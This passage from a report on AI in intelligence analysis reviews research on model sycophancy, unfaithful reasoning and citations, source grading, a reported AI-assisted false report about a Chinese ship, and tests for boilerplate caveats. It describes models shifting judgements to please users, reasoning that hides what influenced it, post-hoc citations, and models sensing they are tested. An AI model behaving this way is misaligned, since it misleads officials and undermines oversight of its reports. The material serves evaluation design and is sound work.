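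Atwell and colleagues tested several models on three tasks, including forecasting how negotiations and other conversations would end, and found robust evidence of sycophantic shifts. These shifts mostly increased errors in models that already reacted too strongly to evidence. In a model that reacts too weakly, they can reduce the error by accident. If the model in the example had raised its estimate only to 58 per cent after the informant's report, an official's enthusiasm might push that estimate to the correct 67.

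Some apparent sycophancy may be a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often moved towards a claim whether or not the user held it, and moved further when its source seemed reliable. When a reliable source contradicted the user, they agreed with the source more often than with the user. That makes flattery less of a concern, but a confident claim in one of an agency's documents could then sway the model just as an official's opinion might.

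Two 2026 studies used questions closer to those in intelligence reports. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 dilemmas about US policy, in areas including diplomacy and energy. They asked 13 models to comment on a news item about each, with and without a description of the user's political group and a first-person opinion. LLM judges placed each answer on a left–right scale. Some models shifted more in response to opinions and others in response to the political group, so a model that resists an official's stated view might still adapt to the official's affiliation.

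Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. This changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far users shifted them. If the same is true of other personas, telling a model to act as an impartial analyst may not protect it from the customer's influence.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) obtained more encouraging results in *Poli-Bias*. They asked seven open models to analyse invented conflicts under international law, for a law student from either the aggressor or the target country. An LLM judge that couldn't see the student's nationality compared the two answers. The researchers scored a shift towards the student's country as +1, a shift away as −1 and anything else as 0. The models' average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and only one was statistically significant.

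A larger bias appeared when the researchers swapped the countries' roles and left the user out. All seven models treated countries in real conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. For example, their answers tended to favour Ukraine over Russia and South Korea over North Korea when each had committed the same act. Some of these differences shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, so the judge may have contributed to them. A model that learned a preference from its training data can therefore lack independence even when the customer has expressed no preference.

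A single prompt may understate the pressure a customer can apply, for example by sending a draft back three times. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding that sustained argument over several turns produces two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

These rates are hard to compare. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Sycophantic advice may also be better than no advice. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, but people who consulted it made more accurate choices where a right answer existed, and their choices became more alike. Making the model more sycophantic weakened that convergence.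 The researchers did not rule out harm in other settings, such as politics, where they said earlier evidence suggests it.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

If a customer's preference changed the estimate, a reader might hope to see signs of that in the model's explanation. Researchers have tested whether a model's chain of reasoning mentions what changed its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In a related test, Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned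 doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the main test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, according to a judge model. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 74.8 per cent, almost double what Anthropic found for the same model, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

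Two of the hints resemble pressures on an analyst. One was a statement that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer, and the models' reasoning acknowledged it in 53.9 per cent of the cases where it had influenced the answer. The other was a statement that the model had chosen a certain answer in a previous conversation, and the reasoning acknowledged it in only 35.5 per cent of such cases. An agency that gives a model last month's assessment may therefore get the same judgement again, with new reasons that don't mention the earlier assessment.

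The exact percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. The lower figure came from a judge model that checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the professor.

An official would normally see only the final answer, which revealed much less. Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

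| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time and never in its answer. The models disclosed the professor hint more often, mentioning it in both their reasoning and their answer in 58.8 per cent of cases. Some of the omissions may have occurred because the prompt told models to select one answer and did not ask them to explain it. But analytic products don't usually include a sentence such as "we raised this estimate because you seemed to expect it", so readers can infer very little from its absence.

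A model can also keep reasoning after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activations, to predict the model's final answer. On easier questions, mostly about recalling facts, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe predicted the model's choice with over 90 per cent confidence from the start, yet the model went through all four options three times. This closely resembles writing an alternatives section after the conclusion is fixed.

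On harder science questions, the text and the probes' predictions developed together much more closely, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests the model was using the reasoning to reach its answer. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations and backtracking were informative even on the easier questions. They occurred about 20 times per thousand steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 45 times otherwise. A forecast about a missile brigade is probably more like a hard question than an easy one, so the model may well weigh the alternatives properly.

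An alternatives section is less informative than these reconsiderations because the template requires it in every report, whereas DeepSeek-R1 backtracked without having to. Analytic products also usually open with the main judgement, and a model writes its text in order, so an alternatives section further down can't have influenced the opening lines. Any real weighing must have happened earlier, in the reasoning or inside the model.

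An alternative views section written after the conclusion can still tell an official about an explanation they had not considered. Human analysts also draft the headline first, once they have done the thinking. But a model that has already chosen its conclusion can pick an alternative that is easy to dismiss, and the result may look just like an honest comparison. An agency could learn more by changing the customer's stated preference and asking again to see whether the conclusion changes.

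### Independence is not contrarianism

A developer worried about sycophancy might train a model to disagree more. Suppose that customers are wrong in 30 per cent of cases, and compare three invented systems:

| System | Dissents when the customer is wrong | Dissents when the customer is right | Chance the customer is wrong, given dissent | Chance the customer is wrong, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
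| Always agrees | 0% | 0% | never dissents | 30% |
| Always dissents | 100% | 100% | 30% | never agrees |
| Follows the evidence | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

An official learns nothing from either of the first two systems, because their answers depend only on the official's own view. The official should be worried when the third system dissents and reassured when it agrees. The third system agrees with the official most of the time, so an auditor who measured independence by counting disagreements would rank it below the system that always dissents.

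An average can hide the same problem. In the experiment by Abboud and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 scored only 0.11, but its answers shifted towards the student's country in 33 per cent of comparisons and away from it in 23 per cent. Some of these shifts may be noise, since any change to a prompt can alter the answer. But the student's nationality was irrelevant to the legal question, so a shift in either direction was a fault. A developer could bring the score to zero by making the model shift away from the student's country more often, but its analysis would then depend even more on the student's nationality.

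## Do source caveats describe the actual sources?

A reader can check a source note more directly than an alternatives section, because the sources exist outside the report. If a note says that an informant has been right before, anyone with access to the informant's file can verify it. Most officials don't have that access, so they depend on the note.

A useful description covers how the source came to know something, how often the source has been right, what the source might gain by lying, and whether anyone independent confirms the account. It also connects the source to the judgement that depends on it. The US rules on this are in ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the directive known as ICD 206, which defines four elements:

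| Element | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote for each source that the text names or that a judgement, alternative or confidence level depends on | Required |
| Source descriptor | Whatever affects the quality of one source, such as access, motive, expertise, age or possible deception | Required where it matters to a judgement |
| Source summary statement | Strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, which matter most, and which confirm or contradict each other | Strongly encouraged |
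| Appended reference citation | Further reading that did not affect the analysis | Optional |

Analysts must add an endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source, so that a reader who learns that an informant lied can find every judgement that relied on that informant. They should cite the most original source available and may not add further reading just to show how much research they did.

For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts take the descriptor from the source document and must explain any substantial change. Software could therefore compare the descriptor with the source document and catch a model that upgraded an informant from "untested" to "reliable". The source summary is harder to check, because someone has to weigh the sources to write it.

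ODNI has agencies remove sourcing information from products intended for public release. A model trained on published assessments would therefore learn from the judgements without the underlying evidence or even the source notes.

A separate standard, ICS 206-01, covers open sources. According to Pangea Research, its 2024 version sets out how analysts should cite social media posts and document their use of AI tools. MeriTalk reported that ODNI cited AI's increasing usefulness as one reason for the update. A note that an analyst used an AI tool is useful, but it doesn't identify the documents that shaped the tool's answer.

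### Why a generic note changes nothing

Suppose that an official thinks the missile brigade is as likely to deploy as not, and then reads that an informant has reported a deployment order. How far the estimate should move depends on how much more often such a report arrives when there is an order than when there isn't:

> odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

For an informant with direct access and a good record, the ratio might be 6, which raises the chance of deployment from 50 to 86 per cent. For one who heard the news second-hand and was wrong the last two times, the ratio might be 1.5, which raises the chance only to 60 per cent.

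Suppose the report says only that "reporting is limited and may be unreliable". That is true of both informants. If the writer would have attached this caveat in either case, the official cannot use it to choose between 86 and 60, and should keep their earlier estimate. The caveat might make a careless reader more cautious, but it would do so just as much if the informant were excellent.

Whether the sources are independent matters just as much. If two independent informants each have a likelihood ratio of 3, their reports together raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent. If one is repeating what the other said, there is only one report, and the chance is 75 per cent. The phrase "multiple sources report" fits both situations. The rule about citing the most original source helps readers notice the repetition, because both endnotes then lead back to the same informant.

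### Letters and numbers

Many agencies grade sources with a code that the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. A letter gives the reliability of the source, and a number gives the credibility of the particular piece of information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
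| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The brigade informant's report might get D3. A grader gives an F or a 6 when there is no basis for a judgment, as with a new source, so neither is a bad mark.

Graders are supposed to choose the letter for the source's reliability and the number for the information's credibility independently, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. But Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that most grades paired matching ranks, such as A1, B2 and C3. Later research suggested that graders judge the information's credibility partly by the source's reliability.

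Irwin and Mandel criticised the criteria as imprecise in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019). "Usually reliable" has no agreed meaning, so two graders could give the same informant different letters without either making a mistake. They also discussed reports that most sources receive a B2, and suggested that this grade is an "accountability sweet spot", high enough to justify using the information but not so high that the grader looks naive. If so, graders choose B2, like a habitual "moderate confidence", because it is easy to defend, whether or not it fits the source.

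Readers of the code are inconsistent too. In 1975, Samet gave US Army captains reports with different grades and asked them which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains were separately asked to put a probability on each grade. In about a third of cases, a captain's own probabilities contradicted his choice or were tied. Captains also gave widely different probabilities for the same grade.

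More recently, researchers asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information with various grades. The analysts thought a report graded E1 (unreliable source, fully credible information) was slightly more likely to be accurate than one graded A5 (reliable source, improbable information), but they rated the A5 report more trustworthy. If a model describes a report as "trustworthy", readers may therefore think about the source rather than whether the information is true.

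If most of the analysts' grades are B2, a model could match most of them by assigning B2 every time, so agreement with analysts would be nearly worthless as a test. A better test would compare each grade with how often reports from that source later proved correct, which requires the agency to keep records of those outcomes.

### Do models weigh credibility when sources conflict?

A model can describe a source accurately and still ignore that description in its estimate. Research on this mostly uses web pages and short invented passages, not intelligence files.

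*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, using real web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models relied mainly on how relevant a page was to the question. They largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Those features are imperfect signs of quality, since a propagandist can add references, but the result suggested that models of the time were matching pages to the question's topic more than assessing sources.

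The 2026 work on sycophancy as in-context updating found that newer models respond to who is speaking. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting claims attributed to different sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

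The effect of repetition is a serious weakness for intelligence work. A search system might retrieve one informant's story five times: in the original report, in two summaries that quote it, and in two later assessments that rely on the summaries. A model that counted these as five sources would raise its estimate too far, and could then truthfully write that several documents support the judgement.

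A model can also prefer official sources in general without evaluating sources well. A foreign ministry may have a strong motive to lie about its own brigade, while an anonymous post with a photograph of the brigade's convoy may be reliable. The analyst has to ask what this source could know about this question. To find out whether a model does that, someone would have to change an informant's access or track record and see whether the model's estimate changed.

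### Supporting a claim and being the reason for it

Citations let a reader open the source, which vague source notes don't, but AI systems often cite documents that don't support their claims. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with references. It split the answers into separate statements and checked each against the sources cited for it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems. The agents tended to cite thoroughly, but many of their statements had no support in the sources they listed.

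*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) found a similar problem in medicine. Even with web search, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's statements lacked support from the sources it provided, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Both audits used language models for much of the checking, though the researchers compared the models' verdicts with people's. The systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may have fallen since.

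Even if every citation supported its claim, a reader wouldn't know whether the model had relied on the source. A source supports a claim if it contains the claim, while the model relied on the source if it would have written something different without it. A model might base its view of the brigade on an earlier assessment in its files, then search for a document that agrees and cite that one. The citation would pass an audit, but the reader would be wrong about where the judgement came from.

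A model may cite a source it didn't rely on, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of a model's citations were unfaithful in this sense. Models also rely on things they don't cite. In Young's experiments, they often didn't mention that an answer presented as their own earlier one had influenced them.

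A mismatch between the sources a report cites and the ones the model used matters more for some claims than others. If a report says that a port has four berths, the reader needs only a document that confirms it, however the model arrived at the number. No document can confirm a judgement that the brigade will probably deploy, so its strength depends on the evidence the model used. If the agency later withdraws the cited informant, an official will lower the estimate, which is a mistake if the informant never affected it. If the agency instead withdraws the earlier assessment that the model did use, the official won't know that the estimate is affected.

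ICD 206 already puts sources that a judgement depends on in the endnotes and related material that didn't affect it in an appended list. A model that finds its references after reaching a judgement should put them in the appended list, because putting them in the endnotes would falsely imply that the judgement depended on them.

It is also harder to show that a model relied on a document than that the document supports the model's claim. An auditor can remove the document and ask again, but if two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing even though the model used both, so the auditor would have to remove them together. Human analysts' endnotes are also an imperfect record of reliance, because people have similar trouble saying which of a dozen reports changed their minds.

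### Drafting a report and verifying it

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for open-source intelligence, which uses publicly or commercially available information, and sorted them by stage of work. Most of the research concentrated on collection and analysis, with much less attention to reporting, dissemination, decision support and verification against other sources.

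More than twenty of the studies listed hallucination (false or invented content) as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system working on its own kind of data. That system, which retrieved documents before answering, hallucinated at a rate of 4 per cent, under conditions that the reviewers considered favourable and impossible to reproduce. If that rate applied independently to each claim, a report with 25 claims would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucination.

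Palmieri and colleagues also compared two ways of testing models on cybersecurity. On CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of questions correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 per cent. CyberThreat-Eval is based on the work of real analysts, who sort raw material, search for context and write a report. None of the models it tested wrote reports or described complex attackers well enough for analysts to accept. A high score on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that a model can write an acceptable report.

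The reviewers recommend that AI systems help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decisions. That is sensible because there is little evidence on verification. But the review may have missed relevant work, since the reviewers selected the studies partly by expert judgement and acknowledge that a repeat search could produce a different set. Agencies may also hold classified evaluations.

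The recommendation assumes that analysts will have time to verify the citations. A system that drafts ten reports an hour with forty citations each gives its reviewers four hundred documents to open every hour. If they check only that the endnotes are there, the reports will look verified even though nobody has checked them against their sources.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report that circulated before anyone checked it thoroughly had said that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

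According to CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. With more help from AI, the analyst rewrote this result in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

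CNN's sources were anonymous, and they did not all vouch for the same things:

| Claim | CNN's sourcing |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four people familiar with the episode |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those people |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |
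| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not determine this |

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the cargo originated, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which oversees operations in the region, also had no immediate comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

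A few days later, three senior Democratic senators asked the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate this and another reported AI failure. Their request doesn't confirm the story, since they cited public reporting and wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination". IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

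Four people described the same episode, which is substantial evidence that something like it happened. The claim that the chatbot caused the error is harder to assess. The public doesn't know which chatbot was involved, what the manifest said or what the analyst asked. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial product or a government system. Intelligence about Chinese cargo also went wrong long before analysts used chatbots. In 1993, the United States accused the freighter *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none.

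The coverage doesn't show how the report described its sources, what level of confidence it gave or whether it had any caveats, so the case can't be used as an example of boilerplate caveats. It does support the narrower point that the report's format could make it look finished without anyone having checked the cargo. By CNN's account, the analyst used AI separately for the finding and for the format. Ynet described the format as one that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, and Schuler wrote that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

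It isn't clear from the coverage whether ICD 206 applied, but it might not have prevented this even if it did. When time is short, as in a crisis or a unit-level military operation, agencies may issue a product without full sourcing and add the sourcing within 30 days. A boarding party would have been on the ship long before then. Officials reportedly stopped the operation by going back to the underlying intelligence while the aircraft were already in the air.

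## Which tests separate form from substance?

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by going back to the intelligence behind the report. An agency can't recheck the intelligence behind every report, but it can test beforehand whether a system's caveats depend on the evidence. An evaluator gives the system the same task with different evidence and compares the reports. Caveats that reflect a judgement about the sources should change when the sources do, while boilerplate will stay the same. This test is easier to run on a language model than on a human analyst, who would remember the first set of evidence when given the second.

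### Changing the evidence

For an evidence-swap test, the evaluator prepares two source files for each case, identical except for the quality of one important source. The system writes a report from each file. A scorer who doesn't know which file a report came from then records whether it warns of weak sourcing. Suppose two systems take the test on 50 matched cases:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
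| Reports with a caveat, weak source | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Reports with a caveat, strong source | 44 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Total caveats | 90 | 53 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.05 | 5.6 |
| Difference between the rates | 4 points | 74 points |
| Rough 95% interval for the difference | −8 to 16 | 61 to 87 |

A caveat from B is much better evidence of a weak source than a caveat from A, although an auditor who only counted caveats would prefer A. If 30 per cent of an agency's judgements rest on weak sources, a caveat from B raises the chance that a given judgement is one of them to 71 per cent, while a caveat from A raises it only to 31 per cent. A's interval includes zero, so A may not be responding to the swap at all. B missed only one more weak source than A, five compared with four.

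The intervals come from the usual approximation, where *p* and *q* are the two caveat rates and *n* is the number of cases:

> difference ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

This calculation treats the two sets of reports as separate samples. An evaluator with the full results could calculate a paired interval, which accounts for how often both reports on the same case had a caveat. The ratio is imprecise because it depends heavily on B's eight caveats about strong sources. A similar approximation gives a range of 3 to 11, so an evaluator should publish both rates as well as the ratio.

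In the brigade example, the evaluator would check the estimate along with the caveat. For a reader who starts at even odds, the likelihood ratios used earlier for the two kinds of informant give these targets:

| Change to the source file | Estimate of deployment | Caveat about the informant |
|---|---|---|
| None (second-hand access, last two reports wrong) | about 60% | Describes both weaknesses |
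| Direct access and a good record | about 86% | Describes a strong source, or disappears |
| Informant's report removed | about 50% | Disappears |
| Informant's code name changed | about 60% | Stays the same |

A system would fail if it wrote "our sources vary in reliability" in all four reports. It would also fail if it described each informant perfectly but put the chance of deployment at 65 per cent every time, because its source notes would have no connection to its judgement.

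The changed code name is a control. Almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's output, so the evaluator needs to know how much the reports vary when nothing important has changed. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested three Qwen models with context changes that restated none of the relevant facts. Changes of this kind moved the study's measure for source history by less than 4 percentage points, but they moved its measure for order by 15 to 26 points, up in one model and down in the other two. Without the control, someone could have mistaken shifts of that size for a response to the evidence.

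The researchers also varied three features of the evidence separately: the source's verified record, how completely the current report identified its target, and whether several reports came from one original or from different ones. In one comparison, two sources disagreed, and the researchers swapped which one had the better record without changing what either currently claimed. A model that weighs track records should tend to side with whichever source has the better one. An agency could copy this design directly, since informants often disagree.

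### Deciding in advance what should change

An evidence swap can mislead if the evaluator is wrong about the correct response. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) introduces TrustSwap, a test in which a model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labeled with its source's reliability. The model gives a verdict and a confidence level, and indicates whether it needs more evidence. The researchers then change only the labels and run the test again. Because the software always picks the model's most probable output, any difference between the two answers must come from the labels.

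In a case the researchers call typical, a small model's confidence fell after the swap and its response included a request for more evidence, both of which they wanted. But its verdict also changed, which they counted as an error. The same thing happened in all five versions of the model they trained.

That rule makes sense if the text of the evidence should settle the verdict. It would be wrong in the brigade case, where the estimate should fall if the informant turns out to be unreliable. But if intercepted messages had already confirmed the order, the informant's record should make almost no difference. Someone who knows the case therefore has to write down the expected changes before seeing any output, and the test should include cases where nothing should change.

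Models may also respond to the presence of evidence more than to its content. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatments in medical questions and the accompanying evidence with unsafe or absurd ones, and the models' answers did not fundamentally change. Giving the models evidence made them less likely to answer "uncertain", even when the evidence violated safety constraints or common sense. This is partly defensible when a model has been asked to go by the evidence, but an intelligence system that grew more certain whenever it received a document would be easy to deceive.

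System B could also get its good result by following a crude rule, such as adding a caveat whenever the file contains the word "unreliable". To catch this, the evaluator can replace the label with the informant's record, such as two earlier reports and what the brigade actually did. None of these three studies used finished intelligence products, so they show how to build the test and some ways models fail it, but not how well a system would do on an agency's own files.

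### Changing the customer's preference

A preference test keeps the source file fixed and changes the customer's stated preference. The evaluator requests the report with no stated preference, with a note that the official hopes the brigade will deploy, and with a note that the official hopes it won't. The note should express a hope, not a belief, because an official's belief might be evidence. Each version of the request needs several runs, since estimates vary between runs even when the request is the same.

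Some parts of the report may legitimately change. ICD 203 requires analysts to address what matters to the customer, so an official responsible for border troops might get a longer passage on implications. The estimate, the confidence level and the description of the sources should stay the same.

A system can pass this test by ignoring everything, so the evaluator has to combine it with an evidence swap:

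| System | Strong informant | Weak informant | Weak informant, customer hopes for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Follows the customer | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| Follows the evidence | 86% | 60% | 60% |

If the evaluator changes only the customer's preference, a system that ignores the evidence will look independent. Changing only the informant will not reveal that a system follows the customer.

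Models often give way to users' opinions in sycophancy experiments, and a model that resists a stated opinion might still yield to an implied one. Real customers seldom say what they want to hear, but their wording may reveal it. An evaluator could imitate this by asking "How soon will the brigade deploy?" instead of "Will the brigade deploy?"

According to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of the prompt to vary what o3 believed its grader would reward, partly because a model that is told this in its prompt may realise it is being tested. A model that reads a blunt note about an official's hopes may realise the same thing.

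### Deleting a caveat

If a caveat carries information, a reader without it should be worse off. To test this, the evaluator gives one group of readers the full report and another group a copy without the caveat, then asks both groups for their own estimates. If the estimates are the same, the caveat may be boilerplate.

A caveat that can be deleted without changing readers' estimates may still be a good one if the writer has already allowed for it. When a report puts the chance of deployment at 60 per cent because the informant is weak, deleting the sentence about the informant may not change anyone's estimate. The evaluator should therefore also ask readers what they would think if the informant withdrew the story, since only those who have seen a good caveat can answer without guessing.

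The same test works for an alternative view. Readers who have seen a good passage on the possibility of an exercise should be able to name something that would make an exercise more likely, such as reload missiles staying in storage. If they do no better than readers who never saw it, the passage probably added nothing.

Accounting researchers have run similar experiments on investors. In *Fruitless effort?*, nonprofessional investors received a specific account of how a company manages its risks, a generic account or none. They judged the company more favourably with the specific account than with none. This shows that the specific account affected their judgements, but not that it made them more accurate. A deletion test has the same limitation, because a caveat can change readers' judgements when it shouldn't.

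Some caveats make a claim about the analysis, such as that the odds would be about even without the informant. To test these, the evaluator doesn't need readers and can instead rerun the system several times without the informant's report. If the estimates stay near the original 60 per cent, the claim has no basis in the analysis. This is the most direct test of a specific caveat, and a careful writer makes it possible by giving a number.

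### Waiting for the outcome

All of these tests can show that a report responds to the evidence, but a system could respond in the right direction and still forecast poorly. To measure its accuracy, an agency has to record what it predicts, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts, for example with the Brier score.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether a system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a system gives each of 20 events a 70 per cent chance, and that this is exactly right. About 14 of them should happen, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 10 to 18, or 50 to 90 per cent, so the agency would learn very little. With 200 forecasts the range narrows to about 64 to 76 per cent, but few offices make 200 comparable forecasts before they replace the system.

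The agency could avoid waiting for outcomes by using old cases. But the model may have read about those outcomes in training, so the events need to be more recent than its training data or too obscure to appear in it. Some judgements can never be scored. An agency may never learn why a foreign general ordered an exercise. If officials act on a warning that a brigade will move and it doesn't, nobody can say whether the warning was wrong or their action prevented the move. The evaluator should report how many judgements were impossible to score, since vague wording can also exclude hard judgements from the results.

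Outcomes can also help test confidence levels, though less directly. A low-confidence estimate rests on thin evidence, so it should tend to move further when new evidence arrives. An agency that updates its estimates every week could compare how far the "low", "moderate" and "high" ones moved over the next month. If all three moved about as far, the labels probably meant little.

An even more useful test would measure whether officials make better decisions with the system's reports. In their review, Palmieri and colleagues found no study that tested whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence were better calibrated, faster or more accurate.

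### Comparing the wording with the model's uncertainty

Another test checks for faithful hedging by comparing the report's wording with the model's own uncertainty, which the evaluator measures from repeated runs or internal activations. For this comparison, someone has to turn the wording into a number without being influenced by what they know about the subject.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a group of LLM judges to score, from 0 to 100, how confident a sentence sounds from its wording alone. Each judge receives examples of hedging phrases with the levels of confidence that people read into them, and instructions to ignore any background knowledge about the content. An agency could use the ICD 203 table for probability words and a method like this for wording the table doesn't cover.

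A model that hedges every answer equally can still get a respectable average score, and different measures of uncertainty can disagree, so the evaluator should compare many cases and use more than one measure. Even if the model's hedging matched its confidence perfectly, that wouldn't show that the confidence was justified.

### Measuring boilerplate in the text

Running a system dozens of times is expensive, so an agency may want a quick way to choose which reports to examine. Accounting researchers have had a similar problem with the long lists of risks in companies' annual reports, and they use computers to measure the boilerplate.

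Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, examined the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries. They looked for four-word phrases that appeared in at least 60 per cent of the reports from a company's home country, and then calculated:

> boilerplate share = words in sentences that contain a common phrase ÷ all words

They left out phrases that appeared in more than 80 per cent of a country's reports or at least 75 per cent of all reports. Most were harmless expressions such as "as a result of", or text regulators required.

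Suppose an agency's reports often contain four-word phrases from "we have moderate confidence in this judgement" and from both stock caveats in the first brigade report. Then 27 of that report's 39 words (69 per cent) are in boilerplate sentences. In the better version, only the confidence sentence counts as boilerplate, at 7 of 81 words (9 per cent).

Companies with less boilerplate tended to have shares that were easier to trade, more institutional owners and more analysts following them. Lang and Stice-Lawrence were cautious about cause and effect, but the pattern suggests that the measure reflects something readers care about.

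The upper limit would need changing for a language model. It usefully keeps an agency's standard definitions of its probability words out of the count, but it would also leave out a caveat such as "our sources vary in reliability" if a model wrote it in 95 per cent of its reports. An agency could avoid this by listing its approved definitions by hand and counting every other common phrase. A model can also easily reword the same empty caveat each time so that no four-word sequence repeats, which would have been tedious for a human writer.

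Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used software to measure how specific companies' risk disclosures were. The software counted specific names and figures, relative to the length of the passage, in seven categories: people, organisations, locations, dates, times, percentages and amounts of money. As a sign that investors care about such details, they cited a 2015 lawsuit against the furniture retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock.

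This measure would work badly on the brigade reports. The only detail it could count in either version is "two weeks", and the better version is twice as long, so it would score as less specific. The reader needs to know an informant's access and track record, but these aren't names, dates or amounts, and analysts often have to leave out a source's name. An agency would need to count details that affect how much to trust a source, which is harder to automate.

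### When boilerplate gives no legal protection

US securities law distinguishes boilerplate warnings from meaningful ones. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company can often defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast that went wrong if it published the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements", which must identify important factors that could make the actual result differ materially. The members of Congress who settled the final text wrote that boilerplate warnings would not be enough.

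In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed partly because the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. The judges in effect ran an evidence-swap test, comparing the text before and after the evidence changed. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to avoid risk factors that could apply to any company, a description close to this report's definition of a boilerplate caveat.

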